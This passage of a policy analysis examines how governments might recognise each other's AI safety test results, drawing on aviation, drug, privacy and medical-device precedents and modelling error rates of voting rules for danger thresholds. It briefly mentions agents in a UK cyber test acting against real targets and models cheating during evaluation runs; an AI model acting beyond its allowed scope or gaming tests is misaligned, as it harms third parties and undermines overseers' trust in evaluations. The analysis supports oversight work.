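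The previous version, from 2000, went up to EAL4. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* says the move to shared profiles was meant to make results comparable and reproducible without greatly raising prices or delaying products. A deeper evaluation probably also depends more on the individual evaluator's judgement, which a foreign agency would find harder to check.

Members can refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with their laws. In particular, a government considering a product for protecting classified information may decline the certificate for that use. It still has to recognise it for other uses, so the national security exception is narrow. The arrangement is not legally binding, and its members have agreed not to enforce it in court.

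### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other's findings when they approve aircraft. The regulator in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it first. Under bilateral safety agreements, other regulators issue their own approvals but accept most of the first regulator's technical findings and examine selected points themselves. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 2008, and it took effect in 2011. Each side has to show that its own regulatory system is reliable, and each takes part in checks on the other's. Either side can stop accepting the other's findings or act immediately against a safety risk.

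The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, approved it later that month. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor. False readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

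China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash. The FAA told other regulators the same day that the aircraft was still airworthy. EASA grounded it on 12 March 2019 without waiting for the FAA, which grounded it the next day.

In October 2019, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents it submitted to the FAA. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. EASA had therefore relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, and neither regulator caught the problem.

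EASA insisted on approving the design changes itself before the aircraft returned to service, rather than deferring to the FAA. It also reviewed other flight-control functions and carried out its own flight tests. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, EASA in January 2021, and China in December 2021. The EU–US agreement remained in force because it had always let each side act alone, but EASA said it would examine American designs more closely.

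Recognition of AI tests could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer gives CAISI a version of a model that performs worse than the real one because of a technical fault. If Britain accepts CAISI's report without running its own test, both governments will underestimate the model's capabilities.

A repeated test is therefore more than wasted effort. In the earlier example of a model exactly at the threshold, an institute that made 10 attempts had a 38% chance of missing the crossing. If a second institute repeats the test independently, the chance that both miss it is:

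0.383 × 0.383 = 0.147

If countries agreed to drop the second test, the chance that nobody noticed a model had crossed the threshold would rise from about 15% to 38%. That increase may be acceptable for a model far below the threshold, but it is a strong reason to keep testing the most capable models more than once.

### Accreditation of laboratories

Countries can also recognise the competence of a laboratory instead of each certificate it issues. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) built a worldwide system for this, based on an arrangement that national accreditation bodies signed in 2000. Each body uses the standard ISO/IEC 17025 to check whether laboratories can carry out particular tests competently, and the bodies regularly evaluate each other. In principle, a report from an accredited laboratory in Kenya should be as credible in Japan as one from a Japanese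 laboratory.

The arrangement has a narrow scope. An accreditation body may confirm that a laboratory can measure lead in paint, but it does not decide how much lead is safe. A body that fails its evaluation can be removed from the arrangement. Regulators can still reject a laboratory's report unless a law or trade agreement obliges them to accept it.

This approach suits AI testing in one respect, because a government could recognise a foreign institute's competence without adopting its views on risk. NIST, which houses CAISI, already runs one of the American accreditation programmes in the ILAC system. But another body would have to accredit CAISI, or NIST would be judging its own staff.

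### Does AI testing meet the same conditions?

All four systems depend on a common standard, audits of evaluators, an exchange of records and a right to suspend recognition. AI testing clearly has only the last of these, and only because no government has promised to recognise another's findings, so each remains free to reject them.

Of the things recognition would require, a common standard is the furthest away. Under the 1998 agreement, an American laboratory can apply European rules because they are published. The US government has not published its threshold for a covered frontier model, and Executive Order 14409 calls for classified tests. UK AISI could not certify a model against that threshold unless the US government shared the criteria. Britain has no legal threshold for CAISI to apply in return, and the EU's compute threshold does not measure hacking ability.

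Countries agree more on methods. The Network's guidance covers how to run and report automated tests, but not tests of agents. In November 2026, Canada, France and four other countries backed the Paris Declaration, along with 10 companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, and the companies agreed to allow some independent testing. The US and Chinese governments had not signed, nor had Google or Meta, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

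A standard test is also of limited use if its results do not predict what a model will do elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that evaluations become less reliable as they move from single models to systems of several agents. Countries could follow the example of Common Criteria's low ceiling and recognise only simple, reproducible tests at first, but those tests may reveal least about the most dangerous models.

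A national security exception would also be much broader for AI than it is under the Common Criteria. A government that rejects a firewall's certificate for its classified networks can still accept it for a town hall. But a model's ability to attack classified networks or help build a weapon is a security matter wherever people use the model. If governments copied the exception without narrowing it, they could use it to reject most of the important findings.

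The drug annex's seven audit criteria give a rough idea of what another country might ask of an AI institute. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the legal power to inspect a developer's models. CAISI's $10 million budget would raise questions about its resources, and its informal reporting to the White House would raise questions about conflicts of interest. UK AISI would have to explain how agents in its cyber test came to act against real targets. The EU AI Office has the legal power but probably too few staff. The drug criteria were written for regulators, so an agreement between advisory bodies could reasonably drop the requirement for legal power and keep the rest.

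No publicly known arrangement gives one government's auditors the right to examine another's AI institute. The closest substitutes are the Network's exercises and the joint tests by CAISI and UK AISI. They showed whether the institutes could produce similar results on a few models. A proper audit would also cover staff training, security and independence from developers.

Arrangements for exchanging records are partly in place. Britain and Canada have promised to exchange information, but Network members share results only as they see fit. The 30-day limit for drug inspection reports would be too long for a release like GPT-6 Astra's. Developers would also need assurance that their secrets would be protected. The 1998 agreement forbids the parties to publish trade secrets they receive, and an AI agreement would need a similar rule for model details and dangerous test results.

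A right to suspend would become useful once governments had promised to accept each other's reports. The 1998 procedure can take 20 days, so an AI agreement would need a way to stop relying on a doubtful report immediately. Suspension would also have to cover past reports, as in the drug annex, which lets a country reconsider documents issued before a suspension if health or safety is at stake. With AI, such a review might come after the developer had published the model's weights, which no government could then recall.

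### Does Article 39 of the AI Act help?

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already allows the EU to authorise a conformity assessment body from a non-EU country to do the work of a notified body, an organisation that checks certain products before sale. The EU must have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the requirements for European notified bodies or offer an equivalent level of compliance.

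Article 39 is in the Act's chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as some facial recognition systems, so it does not cover general-purpose models. The rules for those models are in a separate chapter, which gives notified bodies no role. If the EU and the United States signed an agreement under Article 39, CAISI could perhaps check a high-risk system that contained GPT-6 Astra, but it could not decide for the EU whether Astra itself posed a systemic risk.

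The AI Office could still use CAISI's work as evidence. A developer could include an American test report in the documents it sends to the office, and the office could appoint foreign specialists when it evaluates a model under Article 92. In either case, the Commission would decide how much weight to give the results.

### California's deference to federal standards

The closest existing deference clause for frontier AI is within the United States, in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's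 or stricter.

A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead of California's. The federal standard does not have to require a report to California, so the state may not receive one directly. But a developer that breaks the federal standard after choosing it also violates California law. If the office designated a voluntary federal guideline, it would bind every developer that chose it. The office must cancel the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

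This clause recognises another government's rules as equivalent, the deepest of the four levels, but only for incident reports. California has not agreed to accept a federal finding that a model is below a danger threshold. Large developers must still publish a safety framework, and the clause does not apply to British or European rules. International standards have a weaker role in the law. According to LegiScan's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards.

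Other legislatures may copy California's choices. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They expect many governments to want assurance that developers have tested models properly before release. A legislature could extend the same clause to foreign test reports. It could accept a report if the foreign institute's methods were at least as strict as its own, and withdraw acceptance if those methods became weaker.

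### A first agreement on cyber tests

A realistic first agreement would cover test reports on one type of danger, and cyber capability is the best candidate. Several institutes already run hacking tests, and a computer can often check whether a model has broken into a simulated system. Biology would be harder, because institutes keep more of their results secret and cannot safely test whether a model's advice would produce a working weapon.

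An agreement between Britain and Canada would probably be the easiest to sign, since they are already exploring coordinated evaluations. One between Britain and the United States would matter more, because American companies build most of the models. Either pair could adopt the central promise of the drug annex, that each side relies on the facts in the other's report but decides for itself what to do.

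The two institutes would first agree on a protocol, including how to treat runs in which the model cheats. They could also keep some additional tasks private, so that an error in the shared tasks would not mislead both.

A trial period would come next. It would last perhaps a year, instead of the 24 months in the telecommunications annex, because AI models change quickly. Both institutes would test the same models separately and compare their logs. Each side would also send observers to check security at the other's laboratory. Recognition would begin only if most of the differences in their results fell within the margins of error or had a known cause.

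After that, an institute would send its report within a few days of finishing a test and provide the logs on request. Before testing, it would need to get the developer's permission to share the results. The receiving country could reject a report if it gave a reason, repeat any test on a model close to its own threshold, and suspend the agreement immediately if it lost confidence in the other institute. Countries without a testing institute could join later on the same terms as the consuming members of Common Criteria.

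Such an agreement would have been useful when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. If CAISI had tested the model, Britain could have received a detailed report and used it to warn hospitals, even without access to the model. British experts could also have checked the logs, which would have partly answered the allies' objection to relying on American summaries. But a government willing to withhold a model might withhold the report too. Britain could then suspend the agreement, but that would not help it learn what the model could do.

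## Can developers choose the most lenient country?

Developers can choose the most lenient country to a limited extent. Companies have kept AI products out of Europe, or launched them there late, because of privacy and competition rules. Developers have also decided which public institutes could test a model first. But there is no documented case of a frontier developer moving abroad or picking an evaluator to avoid a finding that its model had crossed a danger threshold. Jurisdiction shopping (choosing a country for its favourable rules) would become more tempting if governments accepted each other's test reports, because a developer could then use one lenient institute's report in several countries.

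### Moving the company or its training

A developer could move its headquarters to a country whose government might be less willing to stop it from training a dangerous model. The move would be expensive. Researchers would have to emigrate, the company could lose government contracts, and its old government might refuse to let it export model weights or advanced chips. The company would still have to follow the rules of every country where it sold its models, including the EU's AI Act.

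No frontier developer is known to have moved to another country for more lenient safety testing. In 2026 some people urged Anthropic to leave the United States, but to escape export controls, not safety tests. After the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, proposed attracting the company's headquarters to the EU with legal certainty, market access and capital. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the idea unrealistic, partly because the Trump administration might retaliate. An opinion piece, CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026), suggested that AI companies look for governments that would promise not to interfere with them in return for investment in infrastructure. A country that made such a promise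 would be competing on leniency, but the piece did not name one.

Anthropic has expanded abroad but kept its headquarters in San Francisco, so it is still subject to American law. The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) reported one such expansion in April.

Moving only the training is easier, because engineers can run a foreign data centre from their home country. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. But the most advanced chips mostly come from American companies, so the US government can set conditions on their export. It also keeps its authority over the developer's executives. There is no public evidence that a developer has chosen a training site to avoid a safety rule.

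### Launching late or not at all

A developer can launch a model first in countries with lenient rules and enter stricter markets later. While it waits, it loses revenue in the stricter markets and may lose customers there to rivals. The best evidence of such delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

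Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until after the study period. The results therefore show that regulation can affect launch dates, but not how developers will respond to a safety rule enforced with fines.

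Some of the delays may have come more from uncertainty than from strictness. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI found greater barriers in the EU, probably because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. Delays also became less common over time. The longest delay for a leading model was the 71 days Europeans waited for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app, although developers there could use it through the API from the start.

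A company that keeps a product out of a market loses all the revenue it would have earned there. Apple accepted part of that loss in June 2026, when it said it could not launch Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU, though it still planned to offer it there on Macs, watches and headsets. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that it said would force it to give rival assistants access to users' private data, according to Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*. The case shows that a large company will sometimes give up part of the European market, although the dispute did not involve a danger threshold.

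GovAI found no public release of a frontier model that a company had delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. It concluded that American national security concerns may now limit European access to these models more than European regulation does.

### Choosing who tests the model

A developer that cooperates voluntarily can favour an institute it expects to be sympathetic, or one with no legal power to act on its findings. This has few drawbacks for the developer, although it may miss useful advice from the institutes it turns away and annoy their governments.

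Access to Anthropic's first Mythos model was unequal. UK AISI tested it in April 2026, while Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, talked with Anthropic but could not test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the EU's institutions still had no access in May, although OpenAI had offered them its own new model. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

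Anthropic may have preferred a tester without legal powers, since the Commission would soon be able to fine developers and UK AISI could not. But UK AISI also had more experience testing frontier models and had worked with Anthropic before. It was hardly a lenient choice, given what it had reported about Mythos's hacking ability. OpenAI's offer to the EU also suggests developers do not always avoid regulators.

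Anthropic caused at most part of ENISA's later wait for access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that around 1 June the company decided to let the agency join Project Glasswing, its programme for testing Mythos before a wider release. The US export controls followed, and on 1 July the Commission said the invitation had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). A government had also narrowed developers' choice when they kept models from UK AISI, reportedly at the White House's request.

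### Citing a favourable result

A developer could easily respond to one institute's adverse finding by citing another's favourable one. But no developer has publicly used one government's clearance to reject another's threshold finding. Anthropic came closest when it defended Fable 5 by pointing to outside tests, including UK AISI's. However, UK AISI had not cleared the model, and the US government had not published a threshold finding for Anthropic to dispute.

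Even if every institute is honest and competent, a developer can benefit from approaching several of them. Take the earlier example in which a model has crossed a threshold if it completes a hacking task in at least 3 of 10 attempts. When its true success rate is 30%, each institute has a 61.7% chance of finding a crossing. If five institutes test it independently, the chance that at least one finds no crossing is:

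1 − 0.617^5 = 0.91

The table gives the chance that a developer gets at least one favourable result.

| Institutes that test the model | True success rate 30% | True success rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 5% |
| 3 | 76% | 16% |
| 5 | 91% | 25% |

A model that succeeds half the time is well above the threshold, but five tests still give its developer a one-in-four chance of a favorable result it can quote. This advantage would be smaller if the institutes used the same tasks, because their errors would tend to coincide.

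### A race to laxity or a Brussels effect?

In a race to laxity, governments loosen their rules to attract companies or stop them from leaving. This is most likely when companies can move cheaply, the host country gains jobs and tax revenue, and people elsewhere suffer most of the harm. A frontier developer cannot move its headquarters cheaply, but it can rent computing power abroad fairly easily. The host country would gain investment, while a criminal could use the model to attack hospitals in any country.

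Governments could also compete quietly by running fewer tests or setting a higher threshold. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from an honest disagreement about risk. So far the danger is theoretical, since no government has publicly raised a threshold to attract a developer.

Strict rules can also spread beyond the place that sets them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies carry EU rules into other countries. A company that must meet strict rules to sell in a large market may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Bradford's conditions for this effect include a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily move out of the regulator's reach, and a product that is costly to make in different versions.

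The EU has a large market, and OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to help pay for training and data centres, as The Decoder noted. Enforcement is less certain, because the AI Office probably has too few staff. A developer trains one expensive model for the whole world, so a European rule about training would probably affect every customer. After training, however, the developer can add a filter for European accounts or refuse to serve them. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, described a scenario in which market pressure gradually leads open-source developers to release models more responsibly, and Europe influences how they do so through trade and the size of its regulated market.

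The Brussels effect is weaker for a pause than for safeguards. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $4 billion in Europe and $16 billion elsewhere. If the EU required safeguards costing $1 billion a year, the company would lose less by complying than by leaving. If the EU instead demanded a pause in development that would cost the company $6 billion worldwide that year, leaving Europe would be cheaper. Several countries could have more influence by making the same demand together. If they accounted for $10 billion of the company's profit, pausing would be cheaper than leaving all of them.

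### How the GDPR concentrated cases in Ireland

Under European privacy law, a company's location determines its lead regulator. National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Under Article 56, *Competence of the lead supervisory authority* (2016), the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Other authorities can still handle some purely local matters.

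Most large American technology companies have their EU head offices in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most of their large cases. Their location is weak evidence that they chose Ireland for lenient privacy enforcement, because low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce also attracted them, and many arrived years before the GDPR.

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to make "relevant and reasoned" objections (European Data Protection Board, 2021). If nobody objects, the lead authority can adopt the decision. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities and can overrule the lead authority.

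The board did so in a case about WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook (now Meta). The Irish authority began investigating in December 2018 whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data and shared it with other Facebook companies. In December 2020 it proposed a fine of €30–50 million, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021). Eight other authorities objected and could not agree with the Irish authority, which referred the dispute to the board on 3 June 2021.

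On 28 July, the board found further breaches and told the Irish authority to reconsider and increase the fine. The authority then fined WhatsApp €225 million, 4.5 to 7.5 times the proposed amount, and ordered the company to correct its practices, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021). Ireland led the case because WhatsApp was based there, but the other authorities still changed the outcome.

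WhatsApp was still fighting the case more than four years later. In February 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) that the company could challenge the board's decision directly, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the merits. By then the Irish authority had collected only €17.5 million of more than €4 billion in fines, according to Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026).

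The board settled the dispute in less than two months, but Ireland had taken two years to produce the draft. The other authorities could not object to a fine until Ireland proposed one. A lead authority for AI could therefore weaken a rule by working slowly, even if other authorities could overrule its decisions.

AI companies can change their lead privacy authority without moving their laboratories. In March 2023, when OpenAI had no EU establishment, Italy's authority acted against ChatGPT on its own, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about a month. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, which gave Ireland the lead role. There is no public evidence that OpenAI chose Ireland to get a more lenient regulator.

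### Medical devices and the breast implant scandal

Makers of medical devices have even more choice. Before a company can sell a higher-risk device in the EU, a notified body must check it. The company can choose any body approved for that type of device, in any member state, and pays for the review. A certificate from one body lets the company sell the device throughout the EU, so a body that becomes known as strict may lose business. In 2012, undercover reporters for the British Medical Journal and the Daily Telegraph found bodies willing to certify a fictitious hip implant modelled on one that its maker had withdrawn for safety reasons.

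The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants that used a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland. PIP secretly filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not inspect PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010 and stopped the sales, but by then hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

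The scandal shows that an evaluator can miss a serious danger by relying on documents and planned visits. It does not show that PIP picked TÜV Rheinland for its leniency, and the company might have deceived a stricter body too. A warning from the United States might also have helped. In 2000, FDA inspectors found serious manufacturing problems at PIP's factory, which also made saline implants for the American market. The FDA sent the company a warning letter, but PIP could keep selling its silicone implants in Europe.

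The EU tightened the rules in its 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. If it withdraws an application before a decision, that body must inform the others. The manufacturer must also disclose any earlier withdrawal or refusal when it applies to another body. Companies can still choose their evaluator, but it is harder to hide a bad result from the next one.

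### Which remedies would work for AI?

Jurisdiction by market is the easiest remedy to adopt because the EU's AI Act already works this way. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, so a developer cannot choose among 27 national regulators as it might under the GDPR. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, months before the enforcement powers began, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would use them to secure access to Mythos if needed. This remedy does little about a model that a company keeps out of Europe or uses only internally.

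Requiring developers to disclose every evaluator they approach would probably bring the most benefit for the effort involved. For each model, the developer would list the institutes it contacted, the version each received, and whether each finished its tests. Readers could then be suspicious of one favourable report if four other institutes had tested the model and their results were missing. The developer would also have to say when a government had asked it to exclude an institute. Some tests are classified, but the developer could still report how many it had left out.

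If AI institutes shared their results, it would be even harder for developers to select a favourable finding. The GDPR requires the lead authority to show its draft decision to the other authorities, but AI institutes have no such duty. Developers may also give institutes less access if they expect a regulator to see the results. The institutes could start by sharing results only with others that have tested the same model. Each would already know some of the developer's secrets, so the developer would have less reason to object.

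A ban on second applications after an adverse finding would suit AI testing poorly. Institutes do not issue certificates, and a developer may have changed the model since the first test. A second test could also reveal a mistake by the first institute, such as giving the model the wrong file name. Even the EU's device rules allow a company to apply elsewhere after a refusal. Governments could instead require a developer seeking another test to give the new institute the earlier report and explain what it had changed in the model or disputed in the finding.

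## Which rule should decide when national findings conflict?

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to pause a harmless one. If three equally good evaluators vote on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the majority will miss fewer dangerous models and raise fewer false alarms than one evaluator alone. Letting any single positive finding trigger a pause is better than a majority vote only if a miss is at least about ten times as harmful as a false alarm. A reasonable compromise is to pause briefly on one evaluator's finding while a panel examines all the evidence. Countries can apply different rules to sales of a model, but a decision about a training run has to apply worldwide.

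### Eight candidate rules

In the earlier example, a developer trains a model in country A and plans to sell it in B and C. A's evaluator reports that the model has not crossed the threshold, but B's reports that it has. C's evaluator cannot tell because it got only the customer version.

| Rule | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The home country decides | No pause | A gains most from the model's success |
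| Each market country decides for itself | B can block sales, and training continues | A criminal in C can attack targets in B |
| An agreed lead evaluator decides | Depends on whom the countries chose beforehand | Nobody corrects the lead evaluator's mistakes |
| The strictest finding wins | Pause everywhere | One mistaken or hostile evaluator can stop a harmless model |
| A majority decides | A tie, because C's evaluator has no finding | Two poor tests can outvote a good one |
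| All must agree before a pause | No pause | One mistaken or lenient evaluator can prevent a pause |
| A panel pools the evidence and judges it once | Depends on the logs from A and B | Evaluators may be unable to share their evidence |
| A provisional pause holds while a panel resolves the conflict | Pause now, final decision later | The panel may be slow |

The best argument for letting the home country decide is that it can enforce its decision. Separate decisions in each market, like those of the FDA and the EMA, suit products whose harm stays mostly where they are sold.

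Giving one lead evaluator the decision would settle conflicts quickly and predictably. Governments could choose a different lead for each danger, such as one institute for hacking and another for biology. They would have to choose before anyone tested the model, or the developer and its critics would each back the institute whose result they liked. They could also let other institutes overrule the lead, as European privacy authorities can overrule Ireland's.

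### How often would each rule be wrong?

Suppose three evaluators with the same access test a model. Each misses a real crossing 20% of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. These rates are illustrative, because nobody knows how often real evaluators are wrong.

Write *m* for the chance of a miss (0.2) and *f* for the chance of a false alarm (0.1).

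Under the strictest-finding rule, a crossing goes unnoticed only if all three evaluators miss it, and a single false alarm pauses a harmless model:

Misses: m³ = 0.2³ = 0.008

False alarms: 1 − (1 − f)³ = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

Under majority rule, at least two evaluators have to make the same mistake. There are three ways to choose which two:

Misses: 3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

False alarms: 3f²(1 − f) + f³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

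If all three must agree before a pause, one miss is enough to let a dangerous model through:

Misses: 1 − (1 − m)³ = 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

False alarms: f³ = 0.1³ = 0.001

The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which one in five has crossed the threshold.

| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Dangerous models missed, of 200 | Harmless models paused, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 10% | 40 | 80 |
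| Strictest finding | 0.8% | 27.1% | 1.6 | 216.8 |
| Majority | 10.4% | 2.8% | 20.8 | 22.4 |
| Unanimity | 48.8% | 0.1% | 97.6 | 0.8 |

Compared with a majority vote, the strictest-finding rule catches 19.2 more dangerous models and pauses 194.4 more harmless ones. It is therefore the better choice if a miss costs more than about ten false alarms:

194.4 / 19.2 = 10.1

The case for the strictest-finding rule weakens as dangerous models become rarer. If one model in 50 had crossed the threshold, a miss would have to be about 124 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the rule.

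The cost ratio is hard to estimate. Suppose a needless pause costs $2 billion and a catastrophe costs $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If one missed crossing in ten leads to a catastrophe, a miss costs $20 billion on average and the two rules are about equally good. If only one in a hundred does, a majority vote is clearly better. A developer would tend to estimate a lower ratio than the public would, because it pays for the pause while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

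### The best number of votes

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the general case. A committee of *n* members accepts a project if at least *k* of them approve. Here the project is a pause, so *k* is 1 for the strictest-finding rule, 2 for a majority of three and 3 for unanimity. If each member votes for a pause with probability *p*, the chance of a pause is:

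h = the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. In the example, *p* is 0.8 for a model that has crossed the threshold and 0.1 for one that has not.

The best *k* also depends on a number that Sah and Stiglitz call β. Here it is the share of harmless models times the cost of a false alarm, divided by the share of dangerous models times the cost of a miss. The best *k* satisfies:

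r^(n − k) × q^k ≥ β ≥ r^(n − k + 1) × q^(k − 1)

In this formula, *q* is 0.8/0.1, or 8, and *r* is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If there are three evaluators and one model in five is dangerous, the best rule depends on the cost ratio as follows.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.28 | Unanimity |
| 0.28 to 10.1 | Majority |
| 10.1 to 365 | Strictest finding |
| Above 365 | Pause every model without testing it |

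The last row shows the limit of the argument for strictness. Someone who thinks a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm should want to pause every such model, even after three negative findings, because too much doubt would remain.

The number of votes required should rise as more evaluators join, but by less than the number of new members, as Sah and Stiglitz found. Suppose all ten members of the Network tested each model with the same error rates. Under the strictest-finding rule, 65% of harmless models would trigger a pause. Requiring four positive findings would cut that to 1.3%, and the evaluators would miss fewer than 0.1% of real crossings. A threshold of four is best for any cost ratio from about 8 to 290. Governments that adopt the strictest-finding rule for three evaluators should therefore revise it before they admit many more.

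Under the strictest-finding rule, evaluators can save work by testing one after another and stopping at the first positive result. In the three-evaluator example, this takes 2.4 tests per model on average. But if the first evaluator raises a false alarm, nobody runs a second test that could expose the mistake.

### The unilateralist's curse

The choice of rule matters even if every government means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any one of several agents can take an action that affects everyone. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risk is too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The most optimistic country therefore decides for all twenty, and the more countries there are, the more likely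 it is that one is too optimistic.

In their model, the action has a true value *V*. Each of *N* agents estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative, so that nobody should act, the chance that at least one agent acts anyway is:

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

F(x) is the chance that an agent's error is below *x*. If *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is 0.841, so a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50%.

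If a developer plans to publish a model's weights and one country permits it, people everywhere can download the model. This is a serious objection to letting each country decide for itself about such models. Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national laws would only recreate the problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

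The curse also applies in reverse, when any one agent can block something the others want. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The strictest-finding rule gives each evaluator a similar veto over a release, so the most pessimistic one decides. In Bostrom and colleagues' five-agent model, a majority vote comes close to the result that perfect knowledge would give.

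That result does not make a majority vote the right rule for danger thresholds. The agents in the model estimate how much good or harm an action would do, so a possible catastrophe already counts heavily in their votes. An AI evaluator reports only whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. Under a majority vote, two evaluators that narrowly failed to detect a crossing can outvote one with strong evidence of an extreme danger. If missing a crossing is much worse than a false alarm, the rule has to allow for that, for example by requiring fewer votes for a pause.

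Evaluators may also change their behaviour to suit the rule. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an agent able to act alone should ask what it would believe if everyone else disagreed. In one version of their model, an agent should act only if it estimates the value of acting to be above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. Likewise, an evaluator whose lone finding could stop a release might demand stronger evidence before reporting a crossing.

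Suppose this raised each evaluator's miss rate from 20% to 30% and cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 5%. Under the strictest-finding rule, the three together would miss 2.7% of crossings, up from 0.8%, and falsely flag about 14.3% of harmless models, down from 27.1%. That could be an improvement, but governments relying on the rule would need to know that the evaluators had become more cautious about reporting a crossing.

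One objection to deferring to the group is that a lone dissenter is sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people can obey a group's decision while still disagreeing with it. An outvoted AI institute should therefore be free to publish its finding, so that others can check it and the developer can reconsider.

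### Shared errors, false reports and unequal access

The three evaluators' errors would not really be independent. If they all use a task that gives the model the wrong file name, they may all underestimate it. Suppose that half the time, a flaw like this makes all three evaluators get the same result, while each still has a 20% chance of a miss and a 10% chance of a false alarm. The miss rate under the strictest-finding rule becomes:

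(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.008) = 0.104

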